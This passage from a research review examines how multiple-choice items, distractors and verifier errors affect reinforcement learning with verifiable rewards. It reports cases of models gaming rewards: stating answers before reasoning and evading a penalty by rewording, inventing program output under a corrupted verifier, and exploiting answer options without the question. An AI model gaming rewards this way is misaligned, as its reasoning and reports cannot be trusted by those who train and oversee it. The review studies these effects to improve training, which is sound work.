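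Duo and colleagues also tried replacing the first stage with a mixture of marking and solving. This did as well in mathematics (79.7%) but averaged 75.0% on five other benchmarks, compared with 78.1% when marking came first. VMR also mixes two kinds of practice, so it might work better if the model trained on choices first and on writing afterwards.

It is less certain that any of this applies to matters of taste, because a rejected poem, unlike a wrong program, may contain no mistake for the model to learn to avoid. Models' ability to judge responses and their ability to generate them also seem able to change separately. In experiments with responses that combine text and images, *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) found that better preference judgment did not lead to a larger gain in generation. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' stories more predictable but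 hardly changed their taste as judges.

### Rewards for the written response

VMR rewards a choice between finished responses. Several other methods reward what the model writes, or the reasoning behind it.

Some methods, such as VeriFree and RLPR, base the reward on the probability the model gives to a reference answer. They work best when the reference is short. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.11, but a 300-token story has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹. Averaging over tokens would avoid these tiny numbers, but the reward would still favour the reference story over equally good ones. According to *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), the experiments with both methods used answers of only about ten words.

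Rubric rewards can handle longer text. A rubric lists criteria, such as whether advice addresses the person's actual problem, and a language model judges how well each response meets them. This gives more specific guidance than a single preference, but the judge can still be biased. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained models with three judges and got responses of similar quality. However, one judge rewarded longer responses, and the model trained with it hit the token limit more often.

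Preference pairs can help check the rubrics. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a model writes a rubric and earns a reward of 1 only if a judge using the rubric scores the preferred response above the rejected one. The preference labels then affect the criteria, which determine the reward for new writing. For a small team, this may be a better use of expert preferences because a person can read a rubric and correct it.

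A judge can also compare the model's responses with each other. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and raised its score on WritingBench from 6.89 to 8.29. On a second writing test, the model scored 1.01 points higher than one trained with an ordinary reward model.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, base rewards on a fact already stored in the program instead of on preferences. Several players write a story or summary from the same material, but one gets a version with important passages hidden. The players then vote on which text came from the incomplete version. They earn a reward for voting correctly and lose reward when their own text attracts votes. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way achieved a win rate of 77.3% in creative writing. The correct answer is certain, but it only identifies who lacked information,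 and a good story can leave out some of its source material.

### A respondent's answer as the key

A preference label is clearer when it comes from one known person. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how particular people would answer political questions. A response was correct if it matched the answer the person had given in a survey, whether or not anyone else agreed.

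Each of 18 Swiss election candidates and 21 American voters had a separate model, trained using 48 questions per candidate and 67 per voter. Each model then predicted the same person's answers to 12 new questions. GRPO rewarded the model for reasoning in a set format and reaching the recorded answer. The SFT demonstrations used reasoning from a larger Llama model, which wrote arguments for both sides of each question.

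This table gives macro-F1 scores (%), which weight each answer option equally, however often people chose it. Random guessing would score 50 on the Swiss questions, which had two options, and 33 on the American ones, which had a third option, "Neutral". In the prompting column, the untrained model saw some of the person's other answers in its prompt.

| Survey | Model | Prompting | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
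|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss, 48 questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | 63.4 | 55.1 | 66.9 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 60.5 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 65.1 |
| | Magistral 24B | 66.2 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 70.7 |
| American, 67 questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.2 | 42.8 | 34.6 | 40.7 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 23.2 | 35.1 | 31.5 | 38.4 |
| | Magistral 24B | 19.2 | 39.2 | 43.8 | 45.4 |

GRPO alone scored below SFT in five of these six comparisons, and in all three on another dataset of German party positions. SFT followed by GRPO did best in every case except Llama on the American survey. On the Swiss questions, GRPO alone was no better than prompting, apart from a negligible lead with Qwen.

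These training sets are smaller than the team's, but the result doesn't show that SFT is generally better with so few questions. SFT had the benefit of a larger model's arguments, and the GRPO reward may have been poorly balanced. A correct answer added 1 point, correct formatting added up to 1 more, and each token above or below a target length subtracted 0.01. Being 100 tokens off the target cancelled out the reward for a correct answer, so much of the difference in reward between attempts could have come from their length.

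The answer keys were also imperfect because, as Berdoz and colleagues note, the same person might answer differently on another day. "Neutral" was the hardest answer to predict, perhaps because it can mean uncertainty, indifference or reluctance to take a side. If the team asks experts to choose between pieces of advice, it could let them mark a pair as too close to call and leave those pairs out of training. It could also show experts some pairs twice to measure how often their choice changes.

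## Experiments on the number and strength of distractors

Distractors lower the chance that a blind guess earns the reward in RLVR, and a tempting distractor gives a model with the matching misconception a wrong answer to choose. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues studied both effects by changing only the wrong options and keeping each question and its correct answer fixed. Most of their runs used 8,000 to 10,000 training questions. None used SFT, so the results can help the team design its items if it has already chosen RLVR, but they can't help it choose between the two methods.

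### Rewards for sound and flawed reasoning

Guo and colleagues split the probability of a reward according to whether the reasoning before the choice was sound:

$$P(r=1) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{correct} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

The second term is the rate of spurious rewards. They then model how often flawed reasoning ends in the correct choice:

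$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{flawed}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is how often the model chooses the key when it isn't guessing, for example because the distractors are easy to rule out.

Suppose an item has four options, and half of the flawed attempts end in a random guess while the other half pick the key with probability $s = 0.6$ because the distractors are implausible. Flawed attempts then earn the reward 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 42.5% of the time. Adding six equally implausible distractors lowers this to 35%. Replacing the original three with plausible ones that cut $s$ to 0.2 lowers it to 22.5%, which is below the 25% expected from chance because a model reasoning from a misconception will reliably pick the option that states it.

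Guo and colleagues don't estimate $\lambda$ or $s$ from data, and in practice adding a distractor would change $s$ as well as $n$. The formula is mainly useful for separating the two things their experiments vary.

### Lucky guesses in a group of eight

A model that can't tell the options apart still produces groups with both right and wrong answers. The table's third column shows how often this happens when all eight attempts are random guesses. The last column extends Wen and colleagues' analysis to different numbers of options. It assumes that 30% of attempts are soundly reasoned and always correct, while the rest are guesses, and shows how much higher the expected advantage is for sound attempts than for guesses.

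| Options | Chance of a lucky guess | Mixed-outcome groups from guessing alone | Lead of sound reasoning over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 25% | 90% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 57% | 1.86 |
| None | About 0% | About 0% | 2.18 |

A high share of mixed-outcome groups is therefore poor evidence that an item suits the model. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, handles the same problem by sampling each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much the image contributed.

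Pure guessing does no systematic harm to the model's reasoning. When the model guesses, its success doesn't depend on the argument it writes before choosing, just as with random rewards. Every argument therefore has an expected advantage of zero, and the updates should roughly cancel unless clipping interferes.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any verifier that makes random mistakes. If the verifier accepts good and bad attempts equally often, training favors neither. If it accepts good attempts more often, the theory predicts slower learning but the same final accuracy. In the table, going from two options to four adds 0.45 to the lead, while going from four to ten adds only 0.36, despite adding three times as many distractors.

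Real training runs have a limited budget, so slower learning can also mean a lower final score. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, a clean verifier led to 20.8% accuracy. When the verifier's acceptance rate was only 0.3 higher for good programs than for bad ones, accuracy was 16.0% if most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6% if most were false acceptances, which include lucky guesses on multiple-choice items.

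The cancellation applies to the reasoning but not to the choice of answer. Attempts that end in the correct answer always get a higher advantage than attempts that don't, so a model trained on the same 200 questions hundreds of times could learn the answers from lucky guesses without getting better at working them out.

Flawed methods that beat chance are a bigger problem. Suppose a model guesses among all four options in half of its attempts at an item, and in the other half rules out two distractors because of their style and guesses between the remaining two options. The overall pass rate is 37.5%. In a large group, elimination has an expected advantage of +0.26 and plain guessing has −0.26, so GRPO makes elimination more common.

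This would reverse if more than 20% of the attempts used sound reasoning and always succeeded, with the rest still evenly split, because the overall pass rate would then exceed 50% and elimination would get a negative advantage. GRPO is therefore most likely to reinforce bad habits on the questions that are hardest for the model.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic verifier errors by training two models on sums of decimals, using 32,000 different questions and a corrupted verifier. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. In other runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the final pass rate was 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model mostly kept reasoning correctly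 after writing "Certainly", but with "python" it wrote code and then made up the output.

They explain the outcomes by conditional advantage, their term for the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to attempts containing the rewarded pattern. Common patterns led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage faded away. A habit such as elimination, which often accompanies partial knowledge, seems more likely to cause a plateau than a collapse. Using a perfect verifier in one step out of ten mostly repaired the plateaus. The team might get a similar effect from occasional steps on open-ended versions of the questions, graded by a careful judge.

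### The number of options in training and testing

For their experiment on option counts, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and set aside 1,413 for testing. They made versions of each question with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the key and randomly removing distractors. Then they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct with GRPO on each version of the other 8,004 questions and tested every model on every version. This table gives part of the results, in accuracy (%):

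| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 4-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen, 2-option test | Qwen, 4-option test | Qwen, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 | 67.8 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 64.2 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 56.2 | 72.2 | 65.2 | 48.6 |
| 6 | 79.6 | 69.6 | 57.9 | 71.2 | 64.4 | 49.7 |
| 8 | 76.8 | 69.7 | 58.2 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 63.7 | 50.1 |

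They conclude that models do best when training and test items have the same number of options, and that performance falls steadily as the difference grows. This somewhat overstates how regular the pattern is. Before averaging, they rescaled the scores on each test to the same spread, so the 2-point range on Llama's four-option test counts as much as the 10-point range on Qwen's two-option test. An accuracy near 55% on 1,413 questions also has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The effects are clear only at the extremes. Training with two options lowers accuracy by 3 to 6 points on a ten-option test, and training with ten lowers it by 3 to 9 points on a two-option test. On the ten-option test, training with anywhere from six to ten options gives similar accuracy.

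Part of the mismatch comes from a bias toward certain answer letters. After training with two options, both models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though Guo and colleagues had spread the correct answers evenly over all ten letters. Training with ten options made the models' choices nearly uniform across the letters.

A larger model had the same problem. Training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with two options raised its accuracy on two-option questions from 81.9% to 86.1%, but on ten-option questions only from 62.6% to 62.9%. Training with ten options raised the two scores to 83.8% and 67.9%, so the gains transferred better from ten options to two than from two to ten.

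Guo and colleagues suggest mixing option counts in the training set when the test format is unknown. With a mixed training set, Llama averaged 66.0% over the five tests, about the same as with its best single count. Qwen averaged 58.8%, slightly below the 59.2% it reached with its best single count. Mixing takes no extra work if the items already have plenty of distractors.

The team's questions start with no distractors, so it matters whether a language model can supply them. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues cut each item to two options and had a model write eight new distractors for it. Qwen scored 50.7% on the ten-option test after training on distractors it wrote itself, slightly more than after training on the original ten options. Llama scored 56.1% after training on its own distractors, which recovered about 60% of what it had lost when the options were cut from ten to two.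 For both models, distractors from much larger models worked no better than their own.

### Distractors that nobody chooses

Exam researchers usually count a distractor as functioning if at least 5% of candidates choose it, and most distractors in the exams they have studied don't reach that level. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, reviewed 514 nursing items with three distractors each. They counted a distractor as functioning only if it met the 5% threshold and strong candidates didn't choose it more often than weak ones did. By this standard, 47% of the items had one functioning distractor or none.

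Medical exams gave similar results. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* covers 480 items, each with four distractors, of which 1.82 functioned on average. In *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*, 68.3% of the distractors were each chosen by fewer than 5% of candidates, and only 2.8% of the 737 items had four that functioned. Easy items had more non-functioning distractors, as expected, because few candidates get those items wrong.

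Rodriguez (2014) summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 27 articles, which found that cutting the options from four or five to three had little effect on an item's difficulty or on how well it separated strong candidates from weak ones. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes the resulting advice to write one correct option and two plausible distractors, because item writers can rarely come up with more.

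In *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index*, 84% of the distractors in a 200-item test functioned. Discrimination, which measures how well an item separates strong candidates from weak ones, averaged 0.23 for items with one functioning distractor and 0.51 for items with three.

These studies tested people, and a model may choose different distractors. But a distractor that is rarely chosen has the same weakness in RLVR. If the model can rule out two of the three distractors in a four-option item, it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Rollouts from one model probably also share more misconceptions than a group of test-takers does, so even fewer distractors may be effective. Lu and colleagues countered elimination by using nine options, but a small team may prefer to find two distractors that its model chooses. For 200 questions, an expert would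 then have to check 400 distractors instead of 1,600.

### Keeping one strong or one weak distractor

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of strength with only two options per item. They sampled eight answers to each ten-option MMLU-Pro question and measured the strength of every distractor, its share of the wrong answers. They then kept the key and a single distractor, chosen at random or for its strength, and trained on the result. This table gives the accuracy (%) on the ten-option test:

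| Distractor kept | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Weakest for the model in training | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| Strongest for the model in training | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| Strongest for the other of these two models | 52.25 | 46.94 |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13 | 46.41 |

Keeping only the weakest distractor, rather than a random one, lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for Llama and 6.8 for Qwen. Both models' responses became shorter, and both soon got many of these items right on every attempt, so GRPO got no training signal from them.

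Using the strongest distractor instead of a random one helped much less, adding 0.8 and 0.3 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that distractors work best when the model being trained is also used to measure their strength. The evidence for this is weak because most of the differences are within the margin of error. Based on this experiment, the team has good reason to remove distractors that its model never chooses, but little reason to search for the strongest one.

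It also doesn't show that two-option training works well in absolute terms. The comparison leaves out the untrained models, and training on ten options gave 58.6% for Llama and 50.1% for Qwen, well above any two-option run. Some of that gap arises because the two-option models were tested on ten options.

The measure of strength is also crude. The model can't choose all nine distractors in eight answers, so the weakest one always has a strength of zero, often in a tie with several others. Strength also doesn't account for how often the model is wrong. If a model misses an item once in eight attempts, the distractor it chose has a strength of 1. If it misses another item all eight times and chooses four distractors twice each, each of them has a strength of only 0.25. With only 200 questions, the team could feasibly sample 64 answers per question and look at the raw counts as well.

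### Iterative Distractor Curation

Guo and colleagues turn these findings into a procedure called Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC), which replaces weak distractors a few at a time:

1. The model that is about to be trained answers the original item several times, giving only a letter. A program keeps the distractors that it chose at least once.
2. If there are too few, a language model writes enough new ones to fill the gaps. A separate check rejects any that mean the same as the key.
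3. The model answers the new version, and the program keeps each new distractor that it chose at least once.
4. Once every place is taken, the language model writes one rival for the weakest distractor. The rival takes its place only if it proves stronger.
5. After seven rounds, the program looks back over all the versions of the item. It picks one with the most working distractors and, among those, the one with the lowest pass rate. Original distractors fill any places that are still empty.

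The team would have no original distractors to start from, so it would begin with step 2.

The paper's worked example is about a man who develops a heart murmur five days after treatment for a heart attack. The model always answered the original item correctly, so all three distractors looked useless. The paper then presents three new distractors, produced through two filling rounds and two replacements, that it says confuse the model, but they are word for word the same as the originals. Unless this is a printing mistake, the procedure discarded three distractors, regenerated them and then measured them as effective.

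A result like that is possible because the measurements come from a small number of answers and are therefore noisy. A distractor's strength also depends on which other options appear beside it. Choosing the version with the lowest pass rate makes the problem worse, because some versions will have looked hard by chance. The team could sample answers to the final version again before training on it.

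Curation takes much less time than training. Guo and colleagues report that, with eight H200 processors and about 10,000 questions, all seven rounds of curation took about 1.5 hours, while RLVR took 18 to 20 hours. They also report that writing distractors took 15 to 20 minutes per round, which would total at least 1.75 hours, so the later rounds were presumably shorter. For 200 questions, the computing time would be negligible compared with the time experts need to check the results.

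### Curated items against short answers

Some laboratories avoid multiple choice by turning such items into short-answer questions. Guo and colleagues compared IDC with three ways of doing this. They trained on about 10,000 four-option questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and tested on five medical benchmarks. The scores are accuracies (%):

| Training items | Qwen, average | Llama, average | Qwen, PubMedQA | Llama, PubMedQA |
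|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.39 | 48.63 | 69.5 | 78.0 |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89 | 49.45 | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Options removed | 40.83 | 50.46 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89 | 50.91 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Rewritten as short-answer questions | 40.36 | 50.49 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
| Multiple choice after IDC | 42.62 | 51.90 | 74.0 | 77.6 |

The gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points in the paper's summary are relative to the untrained models. Compared with training on the original items, IDC gained 1.73 points for Qwen and 2.45 for Llama. Compared with the best short-answer version, it gained 1.73 points for Qwen and only 0.99 for Llama.

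IDC's lead did not hold for Llama on PubMedQA, which asks for short answers. The Llama model trained on curated items did worse there than all three models trained on short answers, and slightly worse than the untrained model. Qwen did best on PubMedQA after training on curated items. Guo and colleagues attribute Llama's result to format, since Llama was also more sensitive than Qwen to a change in the number of options. The team should check its own model for this kind of failure.

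For Llama, even removing the options worked better than keeping the original distractors. This is another reason for the team not to convert questions with short, checkable answers to multiple choice.

Guo and colleagues also report averages over three runs to show that the gains are stable. However, the scores they list there for ordinary RLVR are all within about 0.1 points of the untrained models' scores, and average 1.6 points (Qwen) and 0.9 points (Llama) below the result for original items in the main experiment. The researchers seem to have compared IDC with the untrained models by mistake. The repeated runs do show that IDC's score is stable, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points for each model.

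### Spurious rewards after the changes

To check whether better options improve the reward, Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 judge the reasoning in samples of responses, and people verified the judgments. Using ten options instead of two lowered the rate of spurious rewards from 24.1% to 9.5% in 400 pairs of responses, and IDC lowered it from 26.0% to 11.0% in 200 pairs. These drops are too large to be sampling error. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) likewise found that models trained on image questions reach the correct option by unfaithful reasoning often enough to matter.

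The first result suggests that many flawed attempts did better than chance. If they had all been random guesses, and equally common in both formats, going from two options to ten would have cut the rate to a fifth, or 4.8%. The measured rate was 9.5%.

Harder items also produce fewer correct answers of any kind, which lowers the spurious rate without making a given reward more trustworthy. Suppose the model was right in 75% of attempts with two options and 50% with ten. The spurious share of its rewards would then have fallen from 32% to 19%, a smaller drop than in the spurious rate itself.

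### Distractors the model writes for itself

By default, IDC used distractors from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. When each model wrote its own distractors, the average was 42.39% for Qwen and 52.49% for Llama, compared with 42.62% and 51.90% by default. Distractors from three other large models did no better. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, five sources of distractors gave averages between 54.8% and 55.3%, all above the 53.9% from the original items. A small team can therefore probably generate distractors with the model it is training instead of a stronger one.

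One model can also measure the strength of distractors for another. Qwen's average fell by 0.7 points when Llama chose its distractors, and Llama's rose by 0.2 points when Qwen chose them. These differences are too small to show that a model must select its own distractors.

The main danger is a distractor that is also correct. In 35,000 rounds of generation for 5,000 MedQA questions, Guo and colleagues found 652 duplicates of the correct answer. These duplicates occurred in 222 of the questions (4.44%). Most were synonyms, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1" or "temporal arteritis" for "giant cell arteritis". At the same rate, about nine of the team's 200 questions would get at least one such candidate.

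The check caught these duplicates, but its instructions are to reject a distractor only if it means exactly the same as the key, and to accept it if it differs at all in specificity, certainty or scope. The paraphrase of the key in the boiling-water example could easily pass, because it is slightly vaguer. A model that understands the physics would then sometimes choose it, and IDC would count it as a strong distractor and try to keep it. The experts should therefore look most closely at the distractors the model chooses most often.

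A low pass rate is also an imperfect goal because equally hard questions may not be equally useful for training. *CasePlay* (2026), which generates multiple-choice questions from medical case reports, includes a test in which every training question had a pass rate of 50%. Training on a random selection of these questions raised the average over seven benchmarks from 63.1% to 63.5%. Training on those that a model had rated highly for depth of reasoning, use of several clues and quality of options raised it to 64.3%. The difference is small, and the ratings don't separate distractor quality from the other two criteria.

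### The one smaller experiment

Only one of Guo and colleagues' experiments used a dataset near the size of the team's. They took about 1,000 law questions from MMLU-Pro and used 85% of them to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Over three runs, average accuracy was 61.7% before training, 68.3% after RLVR on the original items and 71.1% after RLVR on the curated ones. RLVR with multiple-choice items can evidently improve accuracy with about 850 training questions. The evidence that curation improves it further is weaker, because the test set had only about 100 questions and the additional gain amounts to roughly three of them.

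## Evidence of guessing, elimination and other shortcuts

In at least one training run on medical questions that rewarded only the final letter, the model learned to give its answer before reasoning. In another run on similar medical questions, the model kept reasoning step by step and made large gains on hard exams.

### Two training runs on medical exam questions

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,178 questions from a version of MedQA with five or more options. They used PPO and gave the model only the questions and the correct letters. It had to put its reasoning in one tagged section and its answer in another. A correct letter earned 1, a wrong letter 0 and a broken format −1. The model's behaviour went through six stages:

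1. It ignored the format and gave brief, unstructured responses.
2. It followed the format but became wordy.
3. It followed the format and reasoned more concisely.
4. It gave the answer at the start of the reasoning section, which became much shorter.
5. It reasoned step by step before the reasoning section, which then held little more than the answer.
6. It went back to reasoning inside the section, in few words, but still gave the answer away early on some questions.

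In stage 4 a response might begin "The correct answer is C" and then explain why. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer can't have influenced it. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising this behaviour, but the model then revealed the answer early with different wording. Deducting points for wrong answers made the problem worse and slightly lowered accuracy. They saw similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model.

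They suggest that the short list of possible answers makes this shortcut possible, since they knew of no similar reports from mathematics or programming. The format penalty may also have contributed, because a short response has fewer chances to break the format, but they didn't test this.

Even the stage 3 reasoning is thin. In one sample, the model considers four drugs for a heart patient and eliminates each as "not the best choice for this patient" without saying what about the patient rules it out.

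Despite all this, the RLVR model roughly matched the SFT model on 1,273 new MedQA questions and scored about 8 points higher on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues infer that the SFT model had learned shortcuts specific to MedQA. But it could only output an answer, while the RLVR model could write some reasoning first. Pan and colleagues' MRI experiment has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues' training set was also about 50 times the size of the team's.

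Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, report a more encouraging result with much smaller sets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,200 or 2,400 closed-ended questions from one of three medical collections, with equal numbers at six levels of difficulty. This table gives the average accuracy (%) over six medical benchmarks, on which the untrained model averaged 50.8%:

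| Source of the training questions | 1,200 questions | 2,400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 59.0 | 59.9 |
| MedMCQA (medical school entrance exams) | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| PubMedQA (generated from research abstracts) | 55.7 | 55.6 |

The final 8-billion-parameter AlphaMed model averaged 61.4% after training on 19,178 questions. Training on 1,200 MedQA questions, a sixteenth as many, produced about three quarters as much improvement. The model attempted each of those 1,200 questions about 128 times over 300 training steps.

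Liu and colleagues attribute the weak PubMedQA results to noisy, uninformative questions. The yes/no format of PubMedQA's training questions may be another reason, since a guess succeeds about half the time. The reward on these questions rose quickly and levelled off after about 20 steps, and the share of questions with both right and wrong attempts fell rapidly.

AlphaMed kept writing out several steps of reasoning before choosing an answer. It started from a larger model that already followed instructions, which Zhang and colleagues had suspected would help. The studies also used different algorithms and prompts, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

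The AlphaMed experiments don't compare SFT and GRPO on the same data, because the SFT models in the tables came from other projects. They also can't rule out better test-taking as a source of the gains. A model trained only on questions it had answered correctly in all five attempts before training beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model trained on GPT-4o's reasoning, on the hardest benchmark. Liu and colleagues warn that scores obtained so easily may not reflect genuine reasoning. They tested the models only on closed-ended questions, across six benchmarks.

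*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper on science benchmarks, conjectures that such shortcuts arise because rewards for final answers teach models to guess an answer and then check it. It does not claim to have shown a causal link. Under such rewards, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and it earns as much reward as a derivation. On a multiple-choice item, the model can take its guesses from the options.

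### Answering without the question

If a model can choose the correct answer with the question hidden, the options must contain some information about the answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* tested 12 language models on 1,000 questions each from the ARC, MMLU and graduate-level SuperGPQA benchmarks. Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning.

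Every model beat chance when it saw only the answer options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC this way, compared with about 25% for guessing. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was visible, but in only 15 when it was hidden. Longer reasoning added little to the options-only scores.

The researchers then read 180 reasoning traces that three of the models produced on ARC. Some relied on superficial cues, as when one model favoured 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, identified what the options had in common or tried to work out the missing question. Given oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees.

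On ARC, the question a model inferred matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time when the model chose correctly and 9% of the time when it chose wrongly. Traces with superficial cues had about half the odds of leading to a correct answer. The models may have seen these public benchmarks in training, though none of the inferred questions matched an original word for word. Reasoning traces don't always show how a model reached its answer, but these passed three basic checks. In one, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time.

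Knowledge of the subject can therefore be enough to answer correctly without the question. In the boiling-water item, for example, the four options mention colder air, weaker gravity and lower air pressure, so a physics student could guess that the question is about boiling at altitude and see that only one explanation is sound. A high options-only score would be no reason to discard the item if students reasoned this way, but it would be if they picked the key because it was the most carefully worded option.

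In one of the paper's examples, the question was what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly. Making options similar is a long-standing rule of exam writing, and this kind of repair is practical for a team with 200 items.

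In the same paper's small training comparison, GRPO's advantage over SFT was larger when the model could see the question than when it saw only the options. The reasoning the model learned was therefore probably not mainly a way of exploiting the options.

### Multiple-choice scores and free answers

Options can also help a model that does read the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. They define exploitation as

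$$E = \left(A_{\text{MC}} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{\text{free}} \cdot \frac{k-1}{k}$$

where $A_{\text{MC}}$ is the accuracy with $k$ options and $A_{\text{free}}$ is the accuracy without them. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right without options and 90% with four. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it would score 70% with options, so its exploitation is 20 percentage points.

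Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Random guessing can't explain a gap that large. Calculating an answer and picking the nearest option can't explain it either, since this accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model answered correctly with options but not without them.

Some of the gap probably comes from the grading. A program marked the free-form answers and counted a number as wrong if the model gave extra digits that didn't match. Huang and colleagues found similar false rejections by other rule-based verifiers.

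Most of the distortion in multiple-choice scores came from models reasoning with the options in view. When a model reasoned about the question before seeing the options, then chose a letter without further reasoning, its multiple-choice score was a good guide to its free-answer score.

Harder distractors did not reliably prevent models from finding the answer without seeing the question. Raman and colleagues compared options-only scores on MMLU, which has four options, and MMLU-Pro, which has ten. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, but nearly all of those that don't routinely reason at length still scored between 0.05 and 0.10. A score of 0.10 on MMLU-Pro corresponds to 19% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the other models did on MMLU.

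None of these models was trained on the items as part of the study, so the results show which shortcuts a model can use, but not how strongly GRPO would reinforce them.

### Cues in the distractors

A model could recognize a generated distractor by its length, its style or how certain it sounds. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis in which a decision tree, a chain of yes/no rules, got almost 80% on the TruthfulQA benchmark without using the questions. The evidence for such cues in model-written distractors is weaker so far. Xin's classifier could barely distinguish human-written correct answers from GPT-5's distractors in GooseReason, but those distractors were mostly small edits of the correct answer.

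How distractors are obtained may matter more than who writes them. For four of the mathematics and programming benchmarks, Raman and colleagues used distractors collected from the wrong answers of 60 models. With the question hidden, these sets were generally harder for models to exploit than benchmarks that were originally multiple-choice. Numbers and program outputs offer few stylistic clues, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of this approach.

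The team could still borrow the idea by asking its model each question without options, collecting the wrong explanations, and having a language model shorten them to the length of the key. These distractors would reflect mistakes the model makes. The language model would also need to reword the key so that its style matches the distractors.

### What laboratories do with multiple-choice data

Several developers avoid the problem by removing the answer options. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes converting multiple-choice questions to fill-in-the-blank or short-answer form to eliminate guessing and assess reasoning better. The final set had 100,000 science and mathematics problems.

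This conversion made answers harder to verify. ByteDance used a language model to compare each answer with the reference answer. On 456 difficult cases, a model that judged directly was right 82.7% of the time, while one that reasoned first was right 99.3% of the time but used far more computation.

*FEVO* also tried to prevent guessing, using DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite each multiple-choice question as an open-ended one built around one of its options, so a single item could yield several new questions. Because rewriting can leave a question without a valid answer, *FEVO* then filtered the results for clarity, completeness and whether they could be solved and checked. The team could apply the same criteria to any of its questions that have short answers.

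*Lingshu* (2025) trained a medical model on a balance of multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It converted multiple-choice questions whose answer was a word or phrase into open-ended ones, to make them harder while keeping the answers checkable. It also cut yes/no questions to 5% of the 100,000 training examples to reduce bias.

The developers had plausible reasons for these design choices, but a strong final model doesn't show that removing the options helped, because many other things went into its training.

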